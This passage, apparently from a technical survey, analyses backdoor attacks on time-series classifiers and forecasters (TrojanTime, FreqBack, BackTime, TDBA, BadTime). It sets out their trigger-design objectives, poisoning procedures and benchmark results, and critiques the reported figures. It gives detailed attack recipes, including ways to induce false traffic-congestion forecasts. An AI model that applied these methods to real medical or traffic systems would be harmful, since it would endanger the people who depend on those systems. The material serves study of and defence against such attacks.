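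They therefore build a pseudo-dataset. The attacker takes any time-series dataset, resizes its windows to fit the model and, for each window and each class, computes an adversarial change that makes the model choose that class. The altered windows need not look like real examples to a person. Inside the model, though, their representations fall close to those of the real training data. The attacker makes a triggered copy of each window and retrains the model to minimise

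$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_{\theta'}(x_i) - f_\theta(x_i)\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta'}(T(x_i)),\, k\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ pseudo-samples, $T$ adds the trigger, $k$ is the target label, $f_\theta$ is the original model and $f_{\theta'}$ is the altered one. The first term aligns the two models' outputs by comparing the raw scores they give to every class, so the altered model has to preserve more than the winning label. The second term installs the backdoor. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Dong and colleagues set it to 1.

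The attacker also freezes the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network using averages and variances recorded during training. Otherwise, retraining would replace these values with those of the artificial data, and the layers would scale real inputs wrongly.

Dong and colleagues tested each part of their method by removing it. With a fixed patch on ECG5000, the full method achieved 100% attack success on InceptionTime, a convolutional network, with 93.9% clean accuracy. Attack success fell to 19.6% without the frozen layers and to 43.2% without the adversarial changes. Removing the alignment left attack success at 100% but reduced clean accuracy to 90.5%. It reduced clean accuracy much more on LSTMFCN, which has recurrent and convolutional branches, from 93.6% to 61.4%.

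### How uneven TrojanTime's results are

The main experiment tested five triggers, taken from Jiang and colleagues' simple designs, on eight UCR datasets and four networks, for 160 runs in all. The fixed patch averaged 86.3% success and reduced average clean accuracy from 81.8% to 73.9%. The random patch reached 90.3% success but lowered accuracy to 67.0%. Power-line noise at three wavelengths succeeded in 66 to 67% of cases, with accuracy between 63.5% and 67.1%.

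Jiang and colleagues found the opposite, that the noise worked better than the patches. Dong and colleagues explain that a patch replaces part of the series and so alters its frequencies more than gentle noise does. How much the model trains on triggered samples may also matter, since TrojanTime makes a triggered copy of every pseudo-sample, while Jiang and colleagues poisoned only a tenth of the samples.

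Many of the highest success rates do not indicate a working backdoor. Of the 160 runs, 83 reached 100%, but in about 50 of these the clean accuracy was exactly what a model would score by giving every window the same label. A model that always gives the target label has perfect attack success by definition, but an ordinary accuracy test would expose it. The clearest example is TwoPatterns, an artificial dataset with four classes, where the MACNN network's accuracy fell from 100% to 25.9%, roughly the share of one class, with each of the five triggers.

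On Earthquakes, even an accuracy test fails to separate the two cases, because always choosing the more common class gives 74.8% accuracy and the original networks scored only 71.2 to 77.0%. On the other datasets, 10 of the 28 runs with the fixed patch achieved at least 90% success and lost no more than five points of clean accuracy. TrojanTime can thus produce a convincing backdoor without the training data, but it did so in only about a third of these runs.

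### What small datasets can support

Some of these datasets are tiny. BirdChicken, a set of outlines traced from images, has 20 training and 20 test windows. KickvsPunch, a set of motion recordings, has 16 training and 10 test recordings, so a poisoning rate of 10% means altering about two recordings. The clean classifiers on KickvsPunch were right only 51 to 54% of the time on two classes, which is close to guessing, so an attack achieves little by preserving their accuracy.

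Success rates from so few windows are also imprecise. Dong and colleagues' rates for Coffee, a set of spectra from two kinds of coffee, are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that they counted 13 test windows. Even if all 13 attacks succeed, the true rate could be as low as 79%. Repeating the training can also change the result. In the main experiment, LSTMFCN with the fixed patch on Coffee had 100% clean accuracy and 84.6% attack success. In the component test, apparently with the same settings, it had 46.4% clean accuracy and 100% attack success.

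TSBA succeeded more often under training control than under data poisoning on the larger datasets too, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of small samples. On ElectricDevices, which has 8,926 training windows and 7,711 test windows, it succeeded on at least 99.4% of triggered windows under training control and about 82% under data poisoning. On ArabicDigits, which has 6,600 training windows and 2,200 test windows, it succeeded on 94.5 to 98.2% under training control and 75.0 to 78.9% under data poisoning.

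Besides being smaller, benchmarks are simpler than deployed systems because their data is already cut into windows, so a patch "at the start" of a window has a definite position. A heart monitor cuts its own windows from a continuous signal, and an attacker who alters the signal may not know where the next window begins.

### What the gap means for a buyer

A buyer of a finished classifier faces the more reliable form of TSBA, in which the attacker controls training. An accuracy test is a weak defence against this attack. TSBA lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points in this setting, which is less than the standard error of three points for a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% tested on 100 windows. The buyer also usually has no honestly trained copy for comparison, and so may not know that accuracy has dropped.

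The attack is less reliable and lowers clean accuracy more when a buyer purchases data and trains the classifier in-house. The buyer can also inspect the data or choose a network that the attacker didn't expect. But a success rate near 80% could be ample for an attacker who needs only one missed alarm, particularly if a failed attempt simply produces a correct reading.

TrojanTime adds the possibility that an attacker alters an honest developer's model in the repository where a buyer finds it. If the developer has published a test score, the buyer can check it and would often notice the average accuracy losses of 8 to 18 points. A cryptographic checksum from the developer would reveal even a change that left accuracy intact. Without real data, the attacker cannot easily tell whether the altered model still works. It did in the best runs, such as InceptionTime on ECG5000, where accuracy fell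 by only 0.3 points, too little to detect reliably even with that dataset's 4,500 test windows.

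## Benchmark tests on classifiers: triggers chosen by frequency

TSBA and TimeTrojan search for triggers among all possible changes to a window. An attacker can narrow the search by first measuring which frequencies affect the classifier most, then building the trigger from those. Huang and colleagues call their version of this attack FreqBack.

The idea comes from image research. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) trained an ordinary image classifier and measured its error rate as they disturbed its inputs at one frequency at a time. They then overwrote the most sensitive frequencies with fixed values in some of the training images, changed those images' labels and trained a new classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger succeeded 99.4% of the time when they poisoned 1% of the images,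 but only 1.5% when they poisoned 0.1%.

### Building a frequency heatmap

FreqBack starts with a classifier trained on clean data. For each frequency band $t$, the attacker adds a wave $U_t$ of that frequency to every window and records the average rise in loss:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[L\big(f(x+\lambda U_t),\,y\big) - L\big(f(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of labelled windows and $\lambda$ sets the size of the wave. Repeating this for every band and channel gives the frequency heatmap. UWave, the gesture dataset, has 315 readings per window, three channels and 352 training windows, so its heatmap requires 332,640 disturbed windows. The computation took 6.5 seconds for one network.

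To illustrate what the heatmap measures, suppose each window has eight readings, numbered 0 to 7. Class A windows contain one cycle of a cosine, $\cos(2\pi n/8)$, and class B windows contain the same wave upside down. The classifier computes a score $s$, the average of readings 7, 0 and 1 minus the average of readings 3, 4 and 5, and gives class A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score is 1.61 for class A windows and −1.61 for class B windows, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 5/6 in both cases, and the loss is $\ln(6/5) = 0.182$.

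Now the attacker adds a one-cycle cosine of height 0.5 to all windows. Every score rises by 0.80. The loss falls to 0.086 for class A and rises to 0.370 for class B, and the average goes up by 0.045. The other frequencies have much less effect:

| Cycles in the window | Change in score | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.80 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

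This classifier is sensitive to low frequencies because averaging neighbouring readings cancels most of a fast wave.

The heatmap can also miss a frequency to which the classifier is sensitive, because the published procedure starts every wave at its peak. If the classifier made the same comparison two readings later, all five cosines would cancel and the heatmap would be zero everywhere, even though a one-cycle sine would change the score as much as the cosine did before. Real networks combine many such comparisons at different positions, so a complete miss is unlikely, but a low value is weaker evidence of insensitivity than a high value is of sensitivity.

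### From the heatmap to a trigger

Huang and colleagues represent the trigger as a set of frequency coefficients $p$ and use the inverse transform $\mathcal F^{-1}$ to turn it into a change in the readings. For each window they minimise

$$L\big(f(x+\mathcal F^{-1}(p)),\,\tilde y\big) + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m}\|S_m-p_m\|^2 + \beta\big(\|p\|^2+\|\mathcal F^{-1}(p)\|^2\big),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the target label, $M$ is the number of channels, $\alpha$ is 30 and $\beta$ is 10. The first term pushes the classifier towards the target. The second pulls the trigger's spectrum towards the heatmap, and the third keeps the trigger small. With one channel and a transform scaled to preserve overall size, the last two terms alone would settle at $p = 0.6S$, a scaled-down copy of the heatmap.

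A heatmap shows how strongly a model reacts to a frequency, but not whether the wave should be upright or inverted. In the example, the second term favours an upright cosine. This helps an attacker targeting class A, but an attacker targeting class B needs an inverted cosine, so the first term has to outweigh the second.

In each round of training, the attacker estimates the heatmap on the current model, computes triggers for half of the training data and retrains the model on clean and triggered windows until it converges. Huang and colleagues used three rounds. After training, the attacker computes a new trigger for each test window by running the same optimisation against the finished model, usually in under a tenth of a second. This is fast enough for many live signals, but the attacker needs both a copy of the model and access to the window.

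### Which frequencies each network responds to

Huang and colleagues drew heatmaps for five networks on eight datasets. The two recurrent networks, BiRNN and LSTM, read the window one step at a time (BiRNN in both directions) and tended to be most sensitive to low frequencies. A plain convolutional network (CNN) and DynamicConv, which adds self-attention to convolution, reacted more to middle and high frequencies. The fifth network, TCN, is also convolutional.

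The convolutional result fits the design of such networks, whose short filters compare readings close together in time. But the pattern is only a tendency the researchers saw in plots, and the heatmaps also changed with the dataset. An attacker who knew only that a victim used a recurrent network could make a reasonable first guess at the frequency band, but couldn't work out the full heatmap.

### Results on eight datasets

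The table gives averages over the five networks, both with random target labels and with a single target label for all windows. Three datasets are new here. Synthetic imitates web traffic, Stock contains weekly share prices, and Eye contains brain recordings made with the eyes open or closed.

| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Accuracy after FreqBack, random targets | Success, random targets | Success, single target |
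|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 83.8% | 83.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Climate | 93.3% | 94.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Stock | 39.8% | 36.5% | 98.2% | 100% |
| ElectricDevices | 68.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Epilepsy | 94.9% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| RacketSports | 84.6% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| UWave | 78.6% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Eye | 96.0% | 94.5% | 99.0% | 98.7% |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as over 90% success with less than a 3% loss of accuracy. Success exceeded 90% on average for every dataset and in 35 of the 40 individual runs. Four of the five weaker runs used the CNN. The fifth, the LSTM on UWave, had the lowest success rate, at 73.9%. With random targets, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on RacketSports and 3.3 on Stock, slightly more than they claim. The Stock figures mean little because the clean models barely beat guessing among three classes.

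These results assume that the attacker controls training and uses a 50% poisoning rate, a setup that Huang and colleagues call ideal for an attacker. They did not test FreqBack with data poisoning alone, where TSBA's success rate fell to about 82%. They also did not test the triggers on a clean model, so the success rates, like TSBA's, may overstate what the backdoor adds.

### The conflicting results for TSBA

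Jiang and colleagues reported a success rate near 100% for TSBA when the attacker controls training. When Huang and colleagues re-ran it with random target labels, its average success rate was below 50% on every dataset except Eye. The choice of target label explains almost all of this difference.

TSBA's generator takes only the window as input, so a given window gets the same trigger whichever wrong class is randomly chosen as the target. A UWave gesture has seven wrong classes. The classifier outputs the same class each time, so it matches the target at most one time in seven on average. With $k$ classes, the expected success rate cannot exceed $1/(k-1)$.

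| Dataset | Classes | TSBA, random targets | Upper limit $1/(k-1)$ | TSBA, single target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 2 | 78.5% | 100% | 90.3% |
| Climate | 3 | 46.3% | 50% | 100% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 41.8% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Stock | 3 | 34.5% | 50% | 89.6% |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 22.9% | 33% | 92.9% |
| RacketSports | 4 | 20.7% | 33% | 95.1% |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 14.4% | 17% | 98.6% |
| UWave | 8 | 11.8% | 14% | 99.0% |

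All the averages fall below the limit. Eye is the exception because it has two classes, so a window's true label determines its target. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator's limited information about the target label.

With a single target, the two papers agree closely on the datasets they share, despite other differences in their setups. On ElectricDevices, Jiang and colleagues measured 99.4 to 100% and Huang and colleagues 96.2 to 99.8%. On UWave, the ranges were 96.4 to 99.1% and 97.6 to 100%, respectively. Jiang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, trained for up to 500 passes and used a ResNet, while Huang and colleagues used a BiRNN, a CNN and DynamicConv.

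The papers' results do differ on clean accuracy. On ElectricDevices, TSBA lowered the accuracy of each of Jiang and colleagues' networks by less than two points. In the re-run, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, mostly because the CNN dropped from 60.5% to 29.2%. The other four networks lost between 1.3 and 2.0 points. The CNN's accuracy also fell on UWave, from 75.0% to 48.9%. Jiang and colleagues did not test this network, so its design could explain the difference, but so could the re-run's higher poisoning rate or shorter training.

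A conclusive comparison of FreqBack and TSBA would give TSBA's generator the target label as a second input, or train one generator per class. It would then run both attacks on the same networks, with 10% of the data poisoned and the same cap on trigger size. FreqBack penalises large triggers but does not cap their size, and Huang and colleagues compare trigger sizes only in plots. On present evidence, FreqBack's advantage with a single target is modest in attack success (an average of 99.3%, against 95.6% for TSBA) and larger in clean accuracy, which falls by about half a percentage point on average with FreqBack and by 5.6 points with TSBA.

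### Is a frequency mismatch the cause of weak attacks?

Huang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks are weak because their triggers disturb frequencies the victim's network is not sensitive to. In their main example, a BiRNN trained on the RacketSports smartwatch data is most sensitive to low frequencies. A patch of random noise and triggers from PGD, a standard gradient method for adversarial examples, mostly disturb the middle frequencies, while TSBA disturbs the middle and high ones.

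This is a correlation, and the paper's results table weakens it, because triggers in the "wrong" band often worked. On the same network and dataset, PGD succeeded 93.4% of the time with random targets and the patch 85.3%. TSBA succeeded 21.3% of the time with random targets, which limit it to about 33%, and 91.1% with a single target.

Huang and colleagues came closest to an intervention when they changed the heatmap term in the trigger objective. Without the heatmap, average success on the seven datasets already ranged from 88.2% to 100%. Adding it changed success by between −1.8 and +2.9 points, with an average gain of 0.6, and raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.9 points. Restricting triggers to low frequencies raised average success by 0.2 points, and restricting them to high frequencies lowered it by 1.0. The full method had the best success rate on three of the seven datasets.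 Many of the differences are tiny. Epilepsy has only 55 test windows, so a different result on one window in one of the five networks shifts the average by 0.4 points.

However, these figures average results from recurrent and convolutional networks, and a frequency band that works on one kind may fail on the other. A more informative test would place triggers of equal size in low and high bands and report results for each network separately. If the mismatch account is right, high-frequency triggers should do clearly worse on a BiRNN than on a CNN.

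Jiang and colleagues' power-line noise is an indirect test of how much architecture matters, since it adds the same repeating wave whichever network the victim uses. Its average success rate over their 13 datasets was 74.5% on TCN, 74.9% on ResNet and 72.4% on LSTM. If the effect depended strongly on architecture, the gap should have been wider, unless the wave happened to suit all three. One plausible reason for the small gap is that a backdoored model trains on its trigger and so can become sensitive to a frequency band that previously did not affect it.

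The heatmap also cannot explain most of FreqBack's lead over PGD. On Epilepsy, FreqBack without the heatmap term succeeded 94.5% of the time on test data, against 79.6% for PGD. PGD's triggers had succeeded 98.3% of the time on training data but generalised poorly to new windows, while FreqBack's success rate fell only from 97.4% on training data to 94.2% on test data. Optimising frequency coefficients may produce triggers that generalise better, or FreqBack's looser size limit may help, but the experiments do not separate these explanations.

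Researchers have tested the choice of band more directly in images. *Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks* describes a trigger that shifts the phase of selected high-frequency components, leaving their strength almost unchanged. The backdoor remained strong when the trigger was moved to two other positions in the spectrum, though success fell from 99.3% to 98.4% and 94.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.1% to 97.9% and 87.6% on CINIC-10, a larger image set.

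### Other spectral triggers

FreqBack seems to have few successors so far among attacks on time-series classifiers. It is the only attack that Xiang and colleagues and *Mind the Intention* describe as working in the frequency domain, and *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defending forecasters, mentions no newer attack on classifiers. These papers cover attacks selectively and could have missed one. The most similar attack, from *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), targets brain-signal classifiers and uses as its trigger a filter that the attacker applies to the recording.

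Image research has moved faster, and some of its attacks hide triggers in wavelets, short waves with a position as well as a frequency. *FreqDoor* (2026) extends frequency triggers to models that process pictures and text together. It blends part of another image's amplitude spectrum into the clean image and keeps the clean image's phase. A wavelet trigger for signals would be a natural next step, because it could confine a chosen frequency to a part of the window where the signal already varies a lot.

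### Filtering and resampling before the model

Many systems filter or resample a signal before classifying it, which could weaken a spectral trigger. A linear filter multiplies each frequency coefficient by a fixed factor $H_k$, so a trigger with transform $G_k$ reaches the model as $H_kG_k$. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, would delete much of a middle- and high-frequency trigger for a convolutional network but leave a low-frequency trigger for a recurrent network nearly intact.

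Resampling can delete a trigger or move it to another frequency. If a system keeps every second reading in a window of 100, the remaining 50 can represent at most 25 cycles. The ripple with 30 cycles then reappears at full height as a wave with 20 cycles. If the system first smooths away everything above 25 cycles, as good practice requires, the ripple disappears.

A filter strong enough to remove FreqBack's trigger could also reduce clean accuracy, because the trigger sits in the bands where the classifier is most sensitive, and the classifier may need those same bands to tell classes apart. Whether filtering helps also depends on the threat model. If the attacker can only poison data, the victim can filter the training data as well, which prevents the model from learning whatever the filter removes. An attacker who controls training and knows about the filter can include it when optimising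 the trigger, and so choose one that survives.

Huang and colleagues tested defences that repair the model or try to reconstruct the trigger, but none that filters or resamples the input. For images, Hammoud and Ghanem proposed two defences that alter the input's spectrum and counter their own attack, but they also described ways for an attacker to get around these defences. Running FreqBack's triggers through a few standard filters would be an easy way to test how much of its success on time series depends on the model receiving the attacker's exact values.

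## Benchmark tests on forecasters: steering the predicted future

A backdoored forecaster has to output a whole false curve, rather than the one wrong label a backdoored classifier outputs. Most of the evidence comes from three attacks. BackTime steers short forecasts through data poisoning alone. TDBA lets the attacker delay the false curve by a different amount for each variable. BadTime steers much longer forecasts, but its attacker controls the training.

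### Trigger and target in one series

In a classification dataset, the attacker can alter a window and its label separately. A forecasting dataset is one long recording that the victim cuts into overlapping windows, so the attacker writes the trigger and then the target pattern into the recording.

Suppose a traffic sensor records vehicle flow every five minutes. The attacker overwrites the four readings from 8:00 to 8:15 with a trigger and the seven from 8:20 to 8:50 with the target pattern. Lin and colleagues used these lengths in BackTime, with models that take 12 readings and predict the next 12. If the forecast starts at 8:20, the history contains the whole trigger and the future contains the whole pattern. If it starts at 8:35, the history contains the trigger and the first three readings of the pattern, so only the last four are left to predict. If it starts at 8:15, the future contains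 the whole pattern, but the history lacks the last reading of the trigger.

Lin and colleagues handle these partial cases with a weight for each window:

$$\beta = \begin{cases} c/7 & \text{if the history contains the whole trigger,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the number of pattern readings in the part to be predicted. The three windows above get weights of 1, 4/7 and 0. Each injection produces seven windows with a weight above zero, and their weights add up to 4. The attacker uses the weights only to design the trigger. The victim doesn't know about them and trains on every window equally.

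The overlap also makes the poisoning rate hard to interpret. BackTime poisons 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables, but each poisoned timestamp involves 11 altered readings, so the attack can change up to $0.03 \times 11 \times 0.30 \approx 10\%$ of all values in the training data. The true share is lower if injections overlap. Evenly spaced injections would leave about 22 unaltered steps between them, and a training window spans 24 steps, so every window would contain at least one altered reading. A 3% rate in forecasting is therefore not comparable to poisoning 3% of the samples in a classification dataset.

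Because a live attacker has only past data, BackTime would compute all four false readings in the traffic example from the six true readings between 7:30 and 7:55. The attacker then has about five minutes to calculate them before inserting the first at 8:00.

### How BackTime designs its triggers

BackTime first selects the timestamps to poison, taking the 3% where a clean model's forecasting error is highest. Lin and colleagues based this choice on a test with PEMS03, a set of traffic counts from 358 highway sensors in California. They trained a clean model, sorted the timestamps into ten groups by its forecasting error, then poisoned one group at a time with the same weak trigger and trained a new model each time. Relative to the clean model's forecasts on the same data, the attack brought forecasts closest to the target in the groups the clean model had predicted worst.

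One plausible explanation is that past values are weak predictors of future ones at these moments, so they do less to counteract the trigger. Part of the effect could also come from how it is measured, because a clean model's forecasts may be further from the target at such moments, which leaves more room for the trigger to move them closer.

The next step is to work out which variables resemble one another. BackTime takes the Fourier transform of each target variable's full training series and keeps the 200 lowest frequencies, which describe trends and daily cycles. A small neural network converts these into a list of features $m_i$ for variable $i$, and the cosine similarity of two such lists gives the strength of the link between the variables:

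$$A_{ij} = \cos(m_i, m_j)$$

The resulting graph connects, for example, two sensors with the same rush-hour peaks. The trigger generator is a graph convolutional network, which combines each variable's recent readings with those of the variables linked to it. Lin and colleagues expect a trigger that works on one variable to work on similar ones.

Ideally, the attacker would choose the triggers $g$ by solving two nested problems:

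$$\min_g \sum_t \beta(t)\, L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(h_t),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t L\big(f_\theta(h_t),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $h_t$ and $y_t$ are the history and the future of the poisoned window at time $t$. In the inner problem, the victim trains a model as usual on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for triggers that bring the trained model's forecasts close to the target pattern. An exact solution would require training a new model for every trigger the attacker tries.

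BackTime approximates this with a surrogate model in place of the victim's. The attacker trains the surrogate on clean data until it forecasts reasonably well, then alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the trigger generator, much as in TSBA. Afterwards the attacker discards the surrogate and releases only the poisoned data.

### BackTime's results

Lin and colleagues tested three victim networks. TimesNet looks for repeating periods in the series. FEDformer and Autoformer are transformers, networks that weigh the parts of a sequence against one another. FEDformer was also the surrogate. PEMS04 and PEMS08 are further sets of California traffic counts.

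The table gives the attack errors for BackTime and three simpler ways of making a trigger. The target pattern is cone-shaped, meaning it rises and then falls back. "Random" uses one random pattern everywhere. "Inverse" trains a model to forecast backwards and uses its prediction of what would have preceded the target pattern. "Manhattan" finds the stretch of training data most similar to the target pattern and copies the readings just before it. The clean model's errors were measured on inputs without a trigger.

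| Dataset and victim | Clean model | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 26.62 | 26.33 | 20.83 |
| PEMS03, FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 16.05 | 17.10 | 14.05 |
| PEMS03, Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 20.55 | 22.13 | 17.68 |
| PEMS04, TimesNet | 51.43 | 46.27 | 33.56 | 38.55 | 25.66 |
| PEMS04, FEDformer | 44.75 | 16.67 | 20.52 | 25.89 | 25.92 |
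| PEMS04, Autoformer | 44.28 | 27.08 | 24.43 | 28.41 | 26.94 |
| PEMS08, average | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather, average | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 73.88 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1, average | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, BackTime roughly halved the average attack error, from 35.62 to 17.52. When the trigger was present, the backdoored models' forecasts were about as close to the attacker's curve as their ordinary forecasts were to the real traffic. BackTime had the lowest attack error in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and network.

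Simple triggers often came close to BackTime, though. On PEMS03 with FEDformer, a random trigger reached 15.70 and BackTime 14.05. On PEMS04, BackTime and Inverse tied at an average of 26.17. Lin and colleagues write that BackTime beat every baseline on PEMS04 with all three networks, but in their own results it did so only on TimesNet. On FEDformer it was the weakest of the four attacks, well behind the random trigger. That is surprising, because BackTime had optimised its triggers against a FEDformer surrogate.

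The comparison is biased both for and against BackTime. The Inverse and Manhattan triggers may exceed the size limit applied to BackTime's trigger, which gives them an advantage. The random trigger went into randomly chosen timestamps, while BackTime's went into the most vulnerable ones, so some of BackTime's lead over the random trigger may come from the choice of timestamps.

An independent test supports the average result on PEMS03. *TimeGuard*, a defence paper, replaced Autoformer with a newer network, SimpleTM. Without any defence, the attack error was 17.77 for the random trigger and 14.20 for BackTime. Both errors are lower than in the original test, but BackTime's is again about 20% below the random trigger's.

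The drop from 35.62 to 17.52 may overstate what the backdoor contributes. Under BackTime's size limits, a forecast that stayed level at the last clean reading before the trigger would have an attack error of at most 0.4 standard deviations. The trigger also holds the last four readings near that level, which could lead even a clean model to forecast a flatter line. Lin and colleagues ran poisoned inputs through a clean model when studying the choice of timestamps, but not in their main results.

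The effect on clean error is also unclear. Clean error rose by about one unit on PEMS03 but fell from 24.34 to 22.60 on PEMS04 and from 12.75 to 8.43 on Weather. On PEMS04, the clean FEDformer had an error of 28.83, compared with 17.95 to 21.51 for the four attacked versions. Poisoned data is unlikely to improve a forecaster that much, so some of the clean models were probably trained badly.

The attack worked with other target shapes. On PEMS03 with TimesNet, the attack error was 20.83 for the cone, 21.96 for a rising trend and 20.96 for a curve that rises and then falls. The attack still worked when Lin and colleagues halved the share of poisoned timestamps to 1.5%. Poisoning more variables strengthened the attack at first but then weakened it, perhaps because links among many target variables are harder to learn.

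### Delaying the false curve

BackTime's target pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same time on every variable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, argue that a real attacker would often want a delay. In their example, an attacker who wants to cause traffic jams inserts a trigger at about 18:00. The model should then predict false congestion on the detour roads after half an hour, on the main highway after an hour, and around metro stations after two and a half hours. Their attack, TDBA, gives each variable its own delay.

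The trigger has to tell the model when to start the pattern. TDBA therefore gives the trigger generator a description of the delay as a small bell curve over the possible starting positions:

$$P_d = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{(d-\Delta)^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen delay, $d$ is a possible delay and $Z$ makes the values add up to 1. A seven-step pattern fits in a 12-step forecast at delays of 0 to 5 steps. For a chosen delay of 2 steps, the six values are 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24, 0.05 and 0.004. These values represent delays of 1 and 3 as nearly right and a delay of 5 as far off, which makes the generator easier to train than an all-or-nothing code would.

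Liu and colleagues built two generators. TDBA-GCN adds the delay code to BackTime's graph network. TDBA-Inv forecasts backwards, taking a future that already contains the target pattern and generating a trigger that could have preceded it. As described, TDBA-Inv reads the complete 12-step future, including the five readings outside the pattern. In a live attack, those five readings would not exist yet, so the attacker would have to guess them.

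Both generators use a modified version of BackTime's window weights. A window's weight still depends on how much of the pattern is left to predict, but it also shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. The loss has separate terms for the forecast positions that should show the pattern and for everything else, so training discourages the generator from changing the rest of the forecast.

The test used the same rates, lengths and three networks as BackTime. Liu and colleagues measured the attack error only where the pattern should appear. Each test window received a random delay for each attacked variable.

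| Dataset | Random | Manhattan | BackTime | TDBA-Inv | TDBA-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.42 | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| PEMS03 | 23.26 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 19.72 | 17.21 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.40 | 27.85 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.79 | 17.52 |
| ETTh1 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.22 | 2.90 |

On every dataset, one of the two TDBA versions has the lowest average error, but neither version outperforms the other methods on all of them. TDBA-Inv had a higher average error than Manhattan on PEMS03, and TDBA-GCN had a higher one than BackTime on ETTh1, a set of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The large gain on Weather also came with a higher average clean error for TDBA-Inv, at 15.63 compared with 10.69 for BackTime.

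BackTime is at a disadvantage in this test. Liu and colleagues trained a separate BackTime generator for each delay, and each generator applied its delay to every variable. If they scored the generators on the random delays, as their description suggests, each had the right delay for only about one variable in six. TSBA had a similar problem when Huang and colleagues tested it with random target labels. The result shows that BackTime can't vary the delay, which was already clear from its design, but not that its triggers are weak.

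The attack error is also a poor test of timing. The Manhattan trigger does not explicitly encode the delay, yet its average error on PEMS03 was only 8% higher than TDBA-GCN's. With Autoformer and a rising target, the two errors were nearly equal, at 17.73 and 17.70. A forecast that roughly follows the pattern's level may score well even if the pattern starts at the wrong time.

Better evidence comes from removing parts of the method. On PEMS03 with Autoformer, the attack error of TDBA-GCN rose from 16.94 to 30.64 without the delay code and to 28.99 without the special loss. But both reduced versions also did worse than a plain random trigger, which scored 25.79 on the same network and dataset, so they may simply have trained badly. A more direct test would be to request a different delay on the same window and measure how far the predicted curve moves. Liu and colleagues show one example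 in which four sensors follow the pattern at four different delays, but they don't report this measurement.

The delays they tested are much shorter than those in their example. PEMS readings are five minutes apart, so the pattern can start at most 25 minutes into the one-hour forecast. A delay of two and a half hours would need a longer forecast, and the model would have to preserve the effect of a short trigger over many more steps.

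GridTroj, the attack in *Mind the Intention*, also separates the trigger from the target. Its position code resembles TDBA's, but gives equal weight to the whole stretch where the pattern should appear. The attacker trains a clean model and checks which parts of the history that model relies on to predict the stretch. If several parts matter, as they might in a series with strong daily cycles, GridTroj divides the trigger among them.

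### Longer forecasts

BackTime and TDBA steer 12 forecast steps. BadTime, by Xiang and colleagues, steers forecasts of 96 to 720 steps from a history of 96 steps. BadTime's trigger has to affect predictions much further ahead, and it makes up a much smaller part of the data.

BadTime first chooses which windows to poison. Of the poisoned windows, 30% are those whose true future is most similar to the target pattern, and 70% are those whose future is least similar. The similar windows are easy to learn from, but the model might learn to predict the pattern from their ordinary features instead of the trigger. In the dissimilar windows, those features suggest a different future, so only the trigger predicts the pattern well.

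The attacker then chooses which variables carry the trigger. BadTime scores each variable's influence on the target variable with a graph attention layer, a small network that weights the links between variables. The main tests used one target variable and two variables with triggers, each with 14 altered readings. Xiang and colleagues say the selected variables usually include the target itself.

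BadTime places each piece of the trigger where it should have the most effect. If changes in temperature tend to precede changes in electricity demand by several hours, a trigger in the temperature series should come several hours before the forecast. For each variable, BadTime tries lags of 14 to 50 steps and chooses the one at which the variable's readings correlate most strongly with the target's later readings. The attacker copies the initial trigger from real data that preceded a close match to the target pattern, then updates it every three passes through the training data.

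The last component is a loss with three separate parts:

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + 0.4\,L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{other}}$$

The first part covers the clean windows. The other two cover the poisoned windows, one for the target variable and one for the remaining variables, whose forecasts should stay accurate. The default weight is 0.4, and the attacker adjusts it for each dataset and network.

Separate averages let the attacker directly set how much the target pattern counts in training, however rare it is. ETTh1 has seven variables, and a 96-step forecast contains 52 steps of the pattern, so the pattern makes up $52/(7 \times 96) \approx 8\%$ of the values in a poisoned window. If 10% of windows are poisoned, it makes up about 0.8% of the values in an ordinary training loss. On Electricity, which records the consumption of 321 customers, the share falls to less than 0.02%.

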